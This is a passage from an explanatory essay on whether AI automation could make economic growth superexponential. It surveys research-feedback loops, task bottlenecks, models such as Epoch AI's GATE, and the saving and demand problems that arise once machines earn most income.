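Researchers at Forethought, the institute that published Davidson and Hadshar's work on robots, have turned estimates like these into probabilities. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, consider three loops that could start once AI does the work of improving AI:

| Loop | Estimate of r | Probability that it accelerates by itself |
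|---|---|---|
| AI writes better AI software | about 1, perhaps slightly more | about 50% |
| AI designs better chips | about 4 | about 65% |
| AI and robots build more chips | more than 1 | about 80% |

Chip design has a much higher r than chip production, but the estimate for design is less secure, which helps explain the order. The estimate starts at about 5, falls to 3 because human thinking is only about 60 per cent of the research input, doubles to 6 because more compute also makes better models, and then drops to 4 because the easy improvements are running out. Physical limits further reduce confidence in it.

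It takes less evidence to show that the production loop can make growth superexponential. Doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build, so r starts at 1, and any improvement in the robots raises it above 1. Scarce raw materials could pull r below 1, though the paper points out that innovation has more than made up for such shortages in the past.

They also add the r values together, as the NBER paper adds its terms. They put the chance of acceleration at about 75 per cent when the software and chip design loops work together, and about 90 per cent with all three loops. If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one would accelerate by itself would be higher, at about 82 and 96 per cent respectively. They expect the loops to succeed or fail together to some extent because, for example, all three would be weaker if extra intelligence did little for research.

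These percentages leave out regulation and other human decisions that might slow AI down, and the authors describe the work as a rough note. They expect r to eventually fall below 1 in every loop, so growth would speed up at first and then slow, following an S-curve.

The sources aren't independent either. Davidson is an author of the NBER paper, this note and one of the estimates in the table of r values. He also worked with Eth on Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which finds that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. Tadepalli works elsewhere and uses different efficiency data, and his lower central estimate is still close to Forethought's "about 1".

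### Growth from data instead of research

All the arguments so far depend on researchers, human or artificial, to improve the technology. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models runaway growth without them. In the model, production generates data, as a self-driving car does with every trip. Data makes machines better at the tasks they already do and lets them take over new ones. This raises production, which generates more data.

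If the stock of machines is fixed, this process is slow. The share of tasks that people do falls as a power law, so each halving takes longer than the one before. For example, if the share is inversely proportional to the time elapsed and is 10 per cent after ten years, it reaches 5 per cent after twenty years and 2.5 per cent after forty.

The result changes when the economy can also invest in machines. Farboodi and colleagues find that output becomes infinite in finite time, even if extra data brings steeply diminishing returns and machines wear out quickly. A simplified version of their model shows why. Once machines do nearly all the work, let

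Y = D^η·K

where D is the stock of data and η (eta) is the elasticity of each machine's output with respect to data. Production adds to both D and K, so they grow roughly in step and Y rises in proportion to K^(1+η). If η is only 0.1, so that doubling the data makes machines just 7 per cent more productive, the exponent is 1.1 and growth accelerates. Data also has an advantage over machines, since in the model it never wears out.

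The same reasoning underlies the experience curves that Davidson and Hadshar use for robots, where production also improves the machines. The paper is purely theoretical and does not estimate when an explosion might happen. It also treats data from production the same whether people or machines did the work. If machines learn much less from their own output than from skilled people, data would stop improving them as automation spread, and growth would settle back towards a constant rate.

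## Must the whole economy be automated first?

Most of the runaway growth described so far happens in an economy where machines already do nearly all the work, but growth might start to speed up much earlier. Davidson and colleagues calculate that this could happen at about 13 per cent automation, though their formula assumes that the tasks left to people never hold back the rest. Progress might also accelerate within a single developer whose AI systems keep improving its software without extra chips. Either possibility would weaken the claim that only the economy-wide loop can sustain superexponential growth.

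### Growth in Epoch AI's GATE model

Epoch AI built a simulation called GATE (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) to connect the engineering of AI with a standard model of the economy. *GATE* (2025) describes how investment leads to output in the simulation. Investment pays for chips, data centres, and research that makes both chips and software more efficient. Together these determine "effective compute", the amount of computing adjusted for better software.

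Developers divide effective compute between training AI and running it. More compute for training lets AI take over a larger share of the tasks that people do now, while more compute for running it supplies more digital workers for each of those tasks. Digital workers, the remaining human workers and ordinary machines produce output. A hypothetical planner, who wants people to consume as much as possible over time, decides how much of that output to reinvest in AI. The economy-wide loop therefore operates from the start of the simulation, when AI does only a few tasks.

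Two members of the project report the results. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, were surprised by how early growth took off:

| Share of tasks AI has automated | Growth of world output in the standard simulation | Growth with three added obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | can exceed 20% a year | |
| 40% | | 12% a year |
| 50 to 70% | passes 30% a year | |
| About 100% | | passes 30% a year |

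The simulation includes obstacles meant to make it more realistic. Developers capture only part of the value of their research, so they invest less. Investors think there is an even chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30 per cent of tasks. Workers who lose a task to AI never move to another one, a deliberately pessimistic assumption. Even with these obstacles, simulated growth at 40 per cent automation matches the best years of the East Asian economies in the twentieth century.

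These growth rates depend on an investment boom that has not happened. In the standard simulation, the planner spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025, or about 24 per cent of world output. The five technology companies in the earlier table spent $381 billion that year. With the first two obstacles added, the planner still spends about 15 per cent of output. Potlogea and Ho don't know why the gap is so large, and they call the simulation's forecast of 23 per cent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

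GATE is therefore more useful for studying how automation affects output than for predicting when automation will happen. The model also leaves out the robots that manual work would need, which probably makes its predicted growth too fast. It omits all technical progress outside AI as well, which makes its predicted growth too slow. Potlogea and Ho conclude that confident predictions of explosive growth and confident dismissals are both hard to defend.

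### Why the slower task governs output

The size of the effect depends on how well more of one task can make up for less of another. Suppose that an economy needs two kinds of work, cognitive and physical. Let C and P be the amounts of each, and let

output = 2·C·P/(C + P)

One unit each of cognitive and physical work produces one unit of output, and doubling both doubles output. But if AI multiplies cognitive work by ten while physical work stays the same, output rises by only 82 per cent, because houses still need bricklayers no matter how quickly architects design them. Without more physical work, even unlimited cognitive work could at most double output.

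Now suppose that cognitive work grows by 50 per cent a year and physical work by 2 per cent, with both rates compounding continuously:

| Year | Cognitive work (start = 1) | Share of income that cognitive work earns | Output (start = 1) | Growth of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 26% a year |
| 2 | 2.7 | 28% | 1.5 | 15% |
| 5 | 12 | 8% | 2.0 | 6% |
| 10 | 148 | 0.8% | 2.4 | 2.4% |

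Growth starts at 26 per cent, the average of the two tasks' growth rates, and falls towards 2 per cent, the rate of the slower task. Cognitive work becomes so plentiful and cheap that more of it adds little, while physical work earns nearly all the income. The first year's growth is therefore a misleading guide to the lasting effect of partial automation.

Economists describe how far tasks can replace each other with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). When σ is 0, the economy needs the tasks in fixed proportions. When σ is 1 or more, it could get by with almost none of any one task as long as it had enough of the others. The example uses a σ of 0.5. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume 0.3 and call tasks that cannot replace each other "weak links". They show that if machines become infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share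 s of the economy, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2 per cent of American output, so making its producers infinitely productive would give a one-time gain in output of 2 per cent if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5, and less if σ is 0.3. If AI became infinitely good at all cognitive work, assumed to be a third of output, the one-time gain would be 18 per cent at a σ of 0.3, 50 per cent at 0.5 and 238 per cent at 0.75.

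Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, illustrates the argument with matrix inversion. Computers have done it at enormous speed for decades, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth will speed up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

### Jones and Tonetti's forecasts

Jones and Tonetti base their forecasts on the history of automation. They estimate that since 1950 the productivity of machines at their tasks in American business has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than that of people at theirs. Automation raises productivity growth because it moves tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they had, they would have lost at least 87 per cent of their productivity growth up to 2023.

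In their model, automation also helps to produce ideas, which lead to better machines and more automation. Growth accelerates for at least the next 50 years, but it reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075 if AI continues the pattern of past automation. In a much faster version, where the whole economy improves as quickly as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060, but only because machines eventually do every task.

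If people keep even 5 per cent of the tasks forever, then at a σ of 0.3, unlimited automation of the other 95 per cent raises output about 3.6-fold. After that, growth falls to the rate at which people get better at the tasks they still do, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 per cent a year. Their examples of such tasks include comforting a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class.

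Much of this work is physical, and its automation will probably lag. AI can write software using chips in a data centre, but rewiring a building takes a robot that can get into the walls, and the stock of robots has been growing far more slowly than the supply of AI chips.

The historical estimates are fragile. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to find out which tasks businesses had automated and when, a step they call heroic. If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT reported, the estimated gap between machines and people falls from at least 3.6 percentage points to at least 0.1. The paper is a preliminary draft, and they warn on its first page that the numbers may change.

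Their critics mostly dispute the pace of automation. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post about a talk by Jones, reports that growth in his fastest scenario reaches 13 per cent by 2040. The blogger expects earlier automation to raise growth to at least 30 per cent by then. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously each group takes bottlenecks.

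### Can automation outrun the bottleneck?

A bottleneck holds growth back only while people still do the task. As machines take over more tasks, displaced workers can move into the remaining ones and get them done faster. In the two-task example, unlimited cognitive work doubles output if the office workers stop working, but if they all become equally good builders, physical work also doubles and output quadruples.

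The same reasoning gives an upper limit on output for any degree of automation. Let h be the share of tasks that people still do, and suppose that all tasks are equally important and that machines do the rest without limit. If displaced workers stay idle, output can rise by a factor of (1/h)^(σ/(1−σ)). If they all move, the factor is (1/h)^(1/(1−σ)). With σ at 0.5, the limits are:

| Share of tasks people still do | Highest output if displaced workers stay idle (start = 1) | Highest output if they all move to the remaining tasks |
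|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 20% | 5 | 25 |
| 5% | 20 | 400 |

This helps to explain how GATE can produce 20 per cent growth with only 30 per cent of tasks automated. Its standard setting corresponds to a σ of about 0.6, twice the value Jones and Tonetti use. At that value, unlimited automation of 30 per cent of tasks makes labour as a whole up to 2.5 times as productive if workers move freely. If labour earns 60 per cent of income, output rises by about 70 per cent. If the change took three years, the economy would grow by about 20 per cent a year, even before building any more machines.

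To keep growing this fast, the economy has to keep automating. The limit on output rises by 30 per cent a year only if h, the share of tasks that people do, shrinks by about 10 per cent a year at GATE's σ, or by about 17 per cent a year at Jones and Tonetti's. In their data, that share fell from 67 per cent in 1950 to 19 per cent in 2023, or by about 1.7 per cent a year. Automation would therefore have to go roughly six to ten times as fast as it has since 1950.

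At that pace, growth is fast but doesn't accelerate. If h shrinks by a constant percentage each year, the limit on output rises by a constant percentage too. Growth can keep accelerating only if h shrinks by a larger percentage each year, which it would if automation produced ideas that led to more automation, as in Jones and Tonetti's model. Their results also depend heavily on how the process ends. If machines eventually do every task, growth explodes. If some task always needs people but their share of the work shrinks towards zero, growth explodes in some of Jones and Tonetti's examples and stays finite in others.

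Some human tasks may not matter for growth. The economist Pascual Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which is necessary for continued growth, from supplementary work, which is not. For example, an economy needs electricity to expand but could presumably expand without live theatre, so actors could keep their jobs without slowing growth. In his analysis, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work as compute becomes more plentiful, and output then grows in proportion to compute.

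An economy could leave a good deal of work to people and still escape the bottleneck. But in Restrepo's result, growth is steady, as in Y = A·K, with compute in place of machines. Growth would accelerate only if compute grew at an increasing rate, which automated research might make possible.

### Software research on a fixed stock of chips

Research on AI software could accelerate without any of this, because it needs neither new factories nor customers. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the standard condition. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and C the stock of chips, so that the number of AI researchers is proportional to C·A. Then

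dA/dt = δ·(C·A)^λ·A^(1−β) = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

Here δ (delta) is a constant and β, as before, measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. The new term, λ (lambda), is at most one and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.7, 1 per cent more researchers make 0.7 per cent more progress. With C fixed, progress accelerates if the exponent on A is above one, which requires λ to be larger than β. If researchers never duplicate work, λ is one and this becomes the last section's condition that β is below one.

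Ord's main objection is that the equation treats improvement as continuous, whereas an AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can contribute. He calls the time this takes the generation time, and he proves that A can become infinite on a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If it has any minimum, however short, A stays finite on every date, no matter how much each generation improves.

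For example, suppose each generation doubles efficiency, the first takes 12 months, and each later one takes 20 per cent less time than the one before. With no minimum time per generation, infinitely many generations would fit into five years. If each generation must take at least three months, the acceleration ends after seven generations, or nearly four years. Efficiency is then 128 times its starting level and doubles every three months after that.

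Ord thinks this kind of ending is likely. Some improvements, such as changing the program that feeds a model its instructions, take seconds but affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. Training a better model takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making machines may take decades. He expects growth to rise from its human pace to a much faster machine pace, hold steady for a while, and then slow as software approaches its limits.

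A few years of rising growth rates would therefore not show that a developer's growth would reach infinity by a finite date. Ord describes a measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If this pattern continued, growth would be superexponential, but the measure would be finite on every date. There would still be reason for concern, since even a steady tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of research into each year.

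### Can thinking replace experiments?

The condition on λ and β also assumes that AI researchers can make good use of a fixed amount of compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* tries to measure whether they can, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. If developers responded by buying far more compute per researcher, compute and researchers can probably replace each other fairly easily.

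The data support opposite answers, depending on how compute is measured. If all compute counts equally, the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, so extra thinking can easily replace missing compute and a software explosion is plausible. If only the number of experiments close in size to the largest models counts, the elasticity is −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that more researchers achieve almost nothing without more experiments. The results differ because the price of a calculation fell, while the largest models grew so quickly that the price of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages.

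Neither result settles the question. Both come from 27 yearly observations of four companies, and the paper had to assume that research compute was always one third of training compute. That assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments, so the lower estimate could be badly wrong, as the paper acknowledges. Epoch AI later estimated that experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. This discrepancy would not matter if the true ratio had been constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was.

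Developers could answer the question better themselves. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that they randomly vary how many researchers and how much compute each team gets or, more cheaply, ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers or twice as much compute.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for coding inside the company had grown 100-fold in six months. A developer would move compute away from experiments only if it expected the extra AI work to be worth more, so the increase is some evidence that experiments are not yet a hard limit. But the share probably started very low, and the first uses of AI researchers are likely to be the most valuable.

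### Narrow and broad capabilities

Even if progress in AI software accelerated, growth in the rest of the economy might not. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which help to produce goods and services. The software loop depends only on the narrow ones. An AI system that keeps getting better at making other AI systems cheaper to train can sustain the loop without getting any better at running a hospital.

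For broad capabilities to accelerate too, progress in software has to keep passing through to them. The paper's condition is that the strength of the software loop plus the rate at which this pass-through changes has to stay above one. If the loop has a strength of 1.2 and each 1 per cent improvement in efficiency weakens the pass-through by 0.3 per cent, the total is 0.9. Efficiency then accelerates while broad capabilities grow more and more slowly.

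This could happen because some work is much easier to check than other work. A developer can tell within minutes whether a change makes a program run faster, and AI can learn from thousands of such tests. Judging whether a manager made a good decision may take years. Cunningham and colleagues expect a software acceleration to bring rapid advances in programming and mathematics but slow progress in messier fields.

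The same kind of bottleneck can appear within software research. Suppose the compute needed to train a model is the sum of what two processes use, and AI can improve only one of them. As that process comes to need almost no compute, the other accounts for nearly all of the total, and overall efficiency stops improving. The formula is the same as in the two-task example, apart from a constant. Some processes also have little room for improvement. If a program already uses a chip at half its full speed, researchers can at most double the program's speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think spurts of progress are likely.

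Ord also warns that a measure of AI progress could rise to infinity on a particular date even if the AI system still couldn't do many kinds of task. For example, the time a system can work before it makes a mistake would become infinite once its success rate on one kind of task reached 100 per cent.

So far, there is more evidence of progress in narrow capabilities than of effects on output. Anthropic's researchers found that when its models and staff disagreed about the next step in a research project, the model's choice was better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models from 2025. The executives in the survey described earlier expect AI to raise their firms' output by only 0.8 per cent over the next three years. They may be underestimating AI, but they also decide how quickly their firms adopt it.

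Even if a software explosion reached all cognitive work, output would rise only once under Jones and Tonetti's formula, by 18 per cent at their σ. By selling that work, the developer might grow much faster than the economy for a while, until its revenue came close to the ceiling described earlier.

### How much of the claim survives

The claim that only the economy-wide loop can become superexponential is too strong if read literally. Output growth could accelerate while people still did many tasks, and progress in AI software might accelerate inside one developer. It is more plausible that output can keep accelerating through many doublings only if machines take over all the work that growth depends on, including the physical work of making chips, robots and power stations.

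The software loop could also start the economy-wide loop, though it could not replace it. A burst of software progress might give a developer AI systems that can design capable robots, which would bring physical work into the loop years earlier than past automation suggests. Cunningham and colleagues allow for such spillovers, since an AI system built to do well on narrow tests might discover a way to learn from very few examples. How likely this is depends on how much software progress raises output, and they found little direct evidence on that.

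## Who buys the output and pays for the investment once machines earn the income?

A developer's growth depends on buyers outside the firm. Critics of the economy-wide loop argue that a whole economy would hit the same limit, because people who lose their jobs to machines also lose the wages they spent on its output. They would stop saving too, and workers' savings pay for part of today's investment. Either problem could occur without the other. An economy could, for example, sell everything it produced and still invest too little to grow.

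### Can an economy sell its output without wages?

Every sale is income to somebody. When a factory sells a car, the money goes to its workers, suppliers, lenders and owners. If machines replace the workers, the owners receive the workers' share too. Total income still equals the value of total output, so somebody can always afford to buy it.

Suppose an economy produces output worth 100. While people do most of the work, they earn 65 and the owners of machines earn 35. After full automation, the owners earn all 100. If they spend 50 on themselves and invest the other 50, all the output is sold, but the economy makes fewer family cars and more robots, chips, power stations and buildings. Workers who own nothing and receive no public support buy nothing. All the output can therefore be sold even if there is mass poverty, so the loss of wages is a stronger objection about living standards than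 about growth.

Investment can replace the workers' spending only if firms expect new machines to be profitable. This is easier in the Y = A·K economy because the return on machines doesn't fall as firms add more of them. But a robot earns money only if someone buys its products. The buyer may be another firm that uses them to make its own products, and that firm needs buyers too. Investors will keep funding this production only if they expect someone to want the final products, such as owners who plan to consume more later.

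Saving and investment plans also have to match. If owners want to save 50 while firms want to spend only 30 on new machines, goods worth 20 go unsold and firms cut production. Interest rates normally fall until firms invest more or owners save less, but central banks cannot push rates far below zero while people can hold cash instead. If rates near zero were still too high to close the gap, machines would sit idle, as workers do in a depression. Firms would want to borrow at almost any interest rate if a new machine earned 45 per cent a year, so a long slump seems unlikely while investors expect such returns. If investors stopped expecting them, we could not use standard growth models to predict how long the slump would last, because those models assume that the economy sells everything it can produce.

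Workers might also keep much of their buying power. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which robots build robots without people, but consumer goods still need both people and machines. If each 1 per cent increase in machines raises the output of consumer goods by a third of a per cent, workers earn two thirds of what people spend on those goods, however many robots there are. When the stock of machines grows by 20 per cent a year, consumption grows by about 7 per cent. If machines can replace people more easily than this in making consumer goods, the workers' share shrinks towards zero. If they can replace them less easily, consumption can grow only as fast as workers become more productive.

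### When lower wages mean less saving

Saving is the harder problem. *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (Sachs and Kotlikoff, 2012) presents a model in which better machines permanently reduce saving. Everyone lives for two periods. The young do unskilled work, spend half their wages and invest the rest in machines and their own skills. In old age they live on the income from both and leave nothing to their children. Machines and skills last for one period, so each generation works with whatever the previous one saved.

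Output in their numerical example is

output = 10·(L + u·M)^0.6·S^0.4

where L is the number of young workers (always 1), M is the stock of machines, S is the stock of skills and u is the number of workers that a unit of machines replaces. (The text of the paper gives both exponents as 0.5, but its results fit 0.6 and 0.4.) Then u unexpectedly rises from 1 to 10:

| | Before | When machines improve | One period later | Long run |
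|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Skills | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Wage of a young worker | 5.10 | 2.53 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Output | 18.1 | 51.9 | 27.7 | 22.7 |

Output nearly triples at first because the existing machines do ten times as much work. But the young compete with those machines, so their wages and savings halve. The next generation therefore starts with fewer machines and skills, and earns and saves even less. In the long run, output is 25 per cent higher than before the improvement and wages are 60 per cent lower. Only the generation that was already old when the machines improved is better off.

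This economy has enough buyers because the old receive nearly all the income and spend all of it. In the table, their consumption rises from 72 per cent of output to about 91 per cent in the long run. Investment falls from 14 per cent of output to less than 5 per cent because the people who still save have so little income.

Sachs and Kotlikoff's remedy is for the government to take about a fifth of the machines from the old when the machines improve. The government uses part of the income from these machines to replace them as they wear out and gives the rest to the young, who can then save more. The stock of machines rises to about 2.15 instead of falling to 0.57, and every generation ends up better off than if the machines had never improved.

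*Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2015) reaches a similar result with software. In its model, programmers write code that firms combine with machines, and old code competes with new. If code becomes more durable, firms at first hire more programmers, wages rise and people save more. Old code then piles up. If each generation wrote the same amount and 30 per cent of the stock became useless per generation, the stock would settle at 3.3 times what one generation writes. Firms need fewer new programs, so wages and saving fall, and eventually the economy has fewer machines to run the code. If the stock of machines falls far enough, output ends up lower than before the code became more durable.

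They sum this up as "supply reduces demand", though low saving causes the damage. Kotlikoff's *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?* later applied the argument to generative AI, which can write its own code.

Both models assume that people save only from wages and leave nothing to their heirs. Benzell and colleagues acknowledge that the harm would not arise if families cared about their descendants as much as themselves, because a shortage of machines would raise interest rates and lead them to save more, but they consider the evidence that families don't behave this way very strong. In their model, harm is less likely if the young save a lot or if software can easily substitute for hardware. In some versions of a related model in *Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015), small improvements in robots leave later generations worse off, while large ones help them.

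Under full automation, the economy-wide loop needs machine owners who save. If all saving came from wages, the loop would stop, because machines would earn nearly all the income, their owners would spend it in retirement, and only a shrinking share of output would go into new machines.

### Would the owners of machines keep saving?

Trammell and Korinek point out that automation could raise or lower the saving rate. At present, people who live mostly on wages save a smaller share of their income than people who live mostly on capital, so shifting income to owners could raise saving. But if retired people held most of the machines, the same shift could lower it.

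They nevertheless argue that saving could not fall fast enough to prevent superexponential growth if machines kept getting better. Their argument uses the standard formula for an investor who plans over the whole future:

growth rate of consumption = (return on machines − impatience)/v

The return is what a machine earns in a year, minus wear. Impatience is the return people need before they will put off any consumption, perhaps 2 per cent a year. The number v measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If v is 1, someone who consumes twice as much values an extra dollar half as much, and if v is 2, a quarter as much.

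In the earlier example, with A at 0.5 and wear at 5 per cent, the return is 45 per cent. The table shows how fast investors would choose to let their consumption grow, and how much of output they would have to save, before and after machines become twice as productive:

| v | Growth a year, A = 0.5 | Share of output saved | Growth a year, A = 1 | Share of output saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 96% | 93% | 98% |
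| 2 | 22% | 53% | 47% | 52% |
| 4 | 11% | 32% | 23% | 28% |

The saving rate hardly changes when A doubles, so growth roughly doubles. If A kept rising, growth would keep speeding up, even though investors with a high v would save a slightly smaller share with each increase.

The argument fails if v rises without limit, and quickly enough, as people get richer. This could happen if owners already had everything they wanted. With v at 20 and A at 1, for example, growth would be under 5 per cent a year. The reader who asked who would buy a car every other day raised much the same possibility, and economic theory alone cannot rule it out.

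It also fails if the owners do not plan that far ahead. Retirees in Benzell and colleagues' model earn high returns too, but have no reason to reinvest them. The outcome therefore depends partly on who owns the machines. Companies that reinvest their profits, state investment funds and rich families that build up fortunes over generations behave more like the investor in the formula than retired workers do.

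### A high-capital economy that sustains itself

In the formula above, people save in order to consume more later. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, assumes that the owners of capital also value wealth for its own sake. Workers in his model own nothing and spend their wages. Owners save more as they get richer, so they accept a lower return:

required return = ρ/(1 + θ·W)

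Here W is the owners' wealth, ρ (rho) is the return they would demand if they had almost no wealth, and θ (theta) measures how much they value wealth for its own sake. If ρ is 6 per cent, owners demand a return of 4 per cent when θ·W is 0.5 and 2 per cent when θ·W is 2.

AI strengthens this effect by moving income from workers to owners. Returns also stop falling once AI labour is worth using, as in the Y = A·K economy. This lasts until a shortage of data, power or organisational capacity stops AI labour from growing.

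Caballero shows that such an economy can settle at either of two levels. The low level has little capital and hardly any AI. The high level has much more of both, and its owners are rich enough to maintain the capital at a low return. An economy with more capital than a threshold between the two can grow to the high level without further help, while one with less falls back to the low level. If owners did not care about wealth for its own sake, the economy would have only one level at which to settle.

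Excessive optimism can take the economy from the low level to the high one. Investors with accurate expectations would never do so, because each would see that current returns do not justify the investment. Suppose investors expect AI to earn 6 percentage points a year more than it does and gradually learn otherwise. At an illustrative speed of learning, their error might shrink to 3 points after four years and 1.5 points after twelve. In the meantime, high share prices encourage firms to build. If the economy passes the threshold before the optimism becomes too weak to sustain the investment, share prices fall back but the larger stock of capital remains. If the optimism fades earlier, the economy returns to where it started.

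The owners pay for the boom by consuming less and by taking the loss when share prices later fall. Workers end up with higher wages because they have more ordinary machines to work with, though their share of total income is smaller. On this account, the companies now building data centres ahead of sales could be overpaying and still make the economy permanently richer.

Caballero's figures are illustrative, and he does not estimate where the threshold lies. In his formula, the threshold is further away when capital wears out faster, as short-lived chips do. Capital and output also stop growing once they reach the high level. The model therefore shows that richer owners might save enough to maintain a far larger stock of machines, but not whether they would finance ever faster growth.

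### Automation breakaway

Part of the money developers raise from outside shareholders and lenders comes from workers' savings in pension funds and banks. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when automation could continue without savings from wages, a point they call breakaway. An economy reaches it when savings from machine income alone, including the income of AI labour, cover the investment that continued automation needs. Breakaway is a possible sign that the economy-wide loop has taken over.

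That investment has to replace worn-out machines and AI systems, maintain the technology that makes human workers more productive, and extend automation to further tasks at some minimum pace. If T is its total cost, the breakaway surplus is

surplus = (s_K·α + s_AI·(1−α)·q)·Y − T

Here Y is output and α is the share of income that goes to ordinary machines. The remainder, 1−α, goes to human and AI labour, and q is the part of it that AI labour earns. Owners save a share s_K of income from machines and s_AI of income from AI labour. Breakaway means the surplus is zero or more.

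The paper gives no numerical example, so take an output of 100, a capital share of 0.35, a saving rate of 0.4 on both kinds of income and a required investment of 25:

| AI's share of labour's contribution (q) | Income of machines and AI labour | Saving from it | Surplus | Share of wages that workers must save to fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35 | 14 | −11 | 17% |
| 10% | 41.5 | 16.6 | −8.4 | 14% |
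| 30% | 54.5 | 21.8 | −3.2 | 7% |
| 42% | 62.5 | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| 50% | 67.5 | 27 | 2 | |
| 100% | 100 | 40 | 15 | |

When AI does a tenth of labour's contribution, owners save only 16.6 of the 25 that automation needs, so automation can continue only if workers save 14 per cent of their wages. Once AI does about 42 per cent, owners can pay for all the investment themselves, and when it does half, they save 27.

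Edhan and Hellman warn that rapid automation could undermine its own funding by cutting wages, and therefore workers' savings, too early. In this example, that would happen only if workers saved a larger share of their income than the owners of AI systems, or if output fell. If workers saved 10 per cent of their wages, total saving would cover the 25 once AI supplied about 23 per cent of labour's contribution.

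An economy can break away while people still do most tasks, because q depends on the amount of AI labour as well as the number of tasks it can do. Suppose AI does a fifth of all tasks, the economy has 25 times as much AI labour as human labour, and the elasticity of substitution between the two is 2. In the paper's production function, AI then earns about 56 per cent of labour income, above the 42 per cent that breakaway requires here.

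Breakaway can also fail when automation is almost complete. If owners saved only 20 per cent of their income, they would save 20 in a fully automated economy, which is still less than 25. The cost of automating the last tasks might also be too high. In the paper's simplest version,

cost of extending automation = c·pace/(1 − b)

where b is the share of tasks already automated, pace is the share of all tasks that the economy newly automates each year, and c is a constant. Suppose that extending automation costs 5 of the 25 when half of all tasks are automated, and that upkeep costs the other 20. At 90 per cent, keeping the same pace costs 25, so the total is 45. Owners could not save that much from an output of 100 even if AI earned everything that labour now earns. If the pace slows in proportion to the tasks that remain, however, the cost stays at 5 and breakaway survives.

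### When breakaway lasts

An economy that has just reached breakaway stays there only if its surplus does not shrink. If the stocks of machines and AI labour stay constant, each further step of automation has to add at least as much to owners' saving as to the cost of the next step.

Automation can increase owners' saving by raising output and by shifting income from workers to AI labour. The income shift can increase saving even if output falls, as it may when AI takes over tasks that people still do better. Suppose that, in the example, automation raises AI's share of labour's contribution from 50 to 55 per cent but lowers output from 100 to 98. Owners' saving still rises, from 27 to about 27.7, so the economy could keep funding automation that lowers its output.

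Workers need not become poorer after breakaway. With everything else fixed, adding AI labour raises total wages if the elasticity of substitution between human and AI labour is below 1/α, which is about 2.9 when α is 0.35, and lowers them if it is above. Automating more tasks can still push total wages towards zero, but jobs disappear more slowly than tasks are automated, because a job needs a person until AI can do all of its core tasks. If AI could do 90 per cent of tasks, picked at random, a job with ten core tasks would still need a person about 65 per cent of the time. Workers might therefore still buy much of the output after investment stops depending on their savings.

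Investors might still use workers' savings even if they could do without them. In the last part of the paper, using these savings adds costs, such as fees to banks and other intermediaries, and giving them up quickly is also expensive. Investors who expect wages to shrink may therefore start giving up workers' savings while the savings are still worth using.

Edhan and Hellman fix the saving rates in advance, which leaves out both the response to high returns in Trammell and Korinek's argument and the wealth effect in Caballero's. They also leave out share prices, difficulty getting credit and who owns the machines. For instance, a pension fund's income from its shares in a chip maker counts as machine income, even though the fund belongs to workers. The model has no demand side, so the economy always sells its output and whatever owners save is available for investment. It therefore cannot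 show a slump in which owners save plenty but firms expect too few customers.

Breakaway does not imply fast growth either. If the stock of machines in the example is worth 200, as it would be with A at 0.5, a surplus of 2 would enlarge it by 1 per cent a year. The surplus of 15 at full automation would enlarge it by 7.5 per cent a year.

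## What would show that the economy-wide loop has taken over?

An economy could pass breakaway, pay for its own automation and still grow slowly, so breakaway alone wouldn't show that the economy-wide loop has taken over. We would also need to know whether AI developers' customers and suppliers have become automated. That will probably happen one industry at a time, with no single date on which the firm loop ends.

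### Why the passage is likely to be gradual

Suppose an insurer pays for AI models that help its programmers. The money comes from premiums, which customers pay mostly out of their wages. If the insurer later lets AI agents write its software, settle claims and order services from other companies, and those companies do the same, its AI budget will depend more and more on what other AI systems produce.

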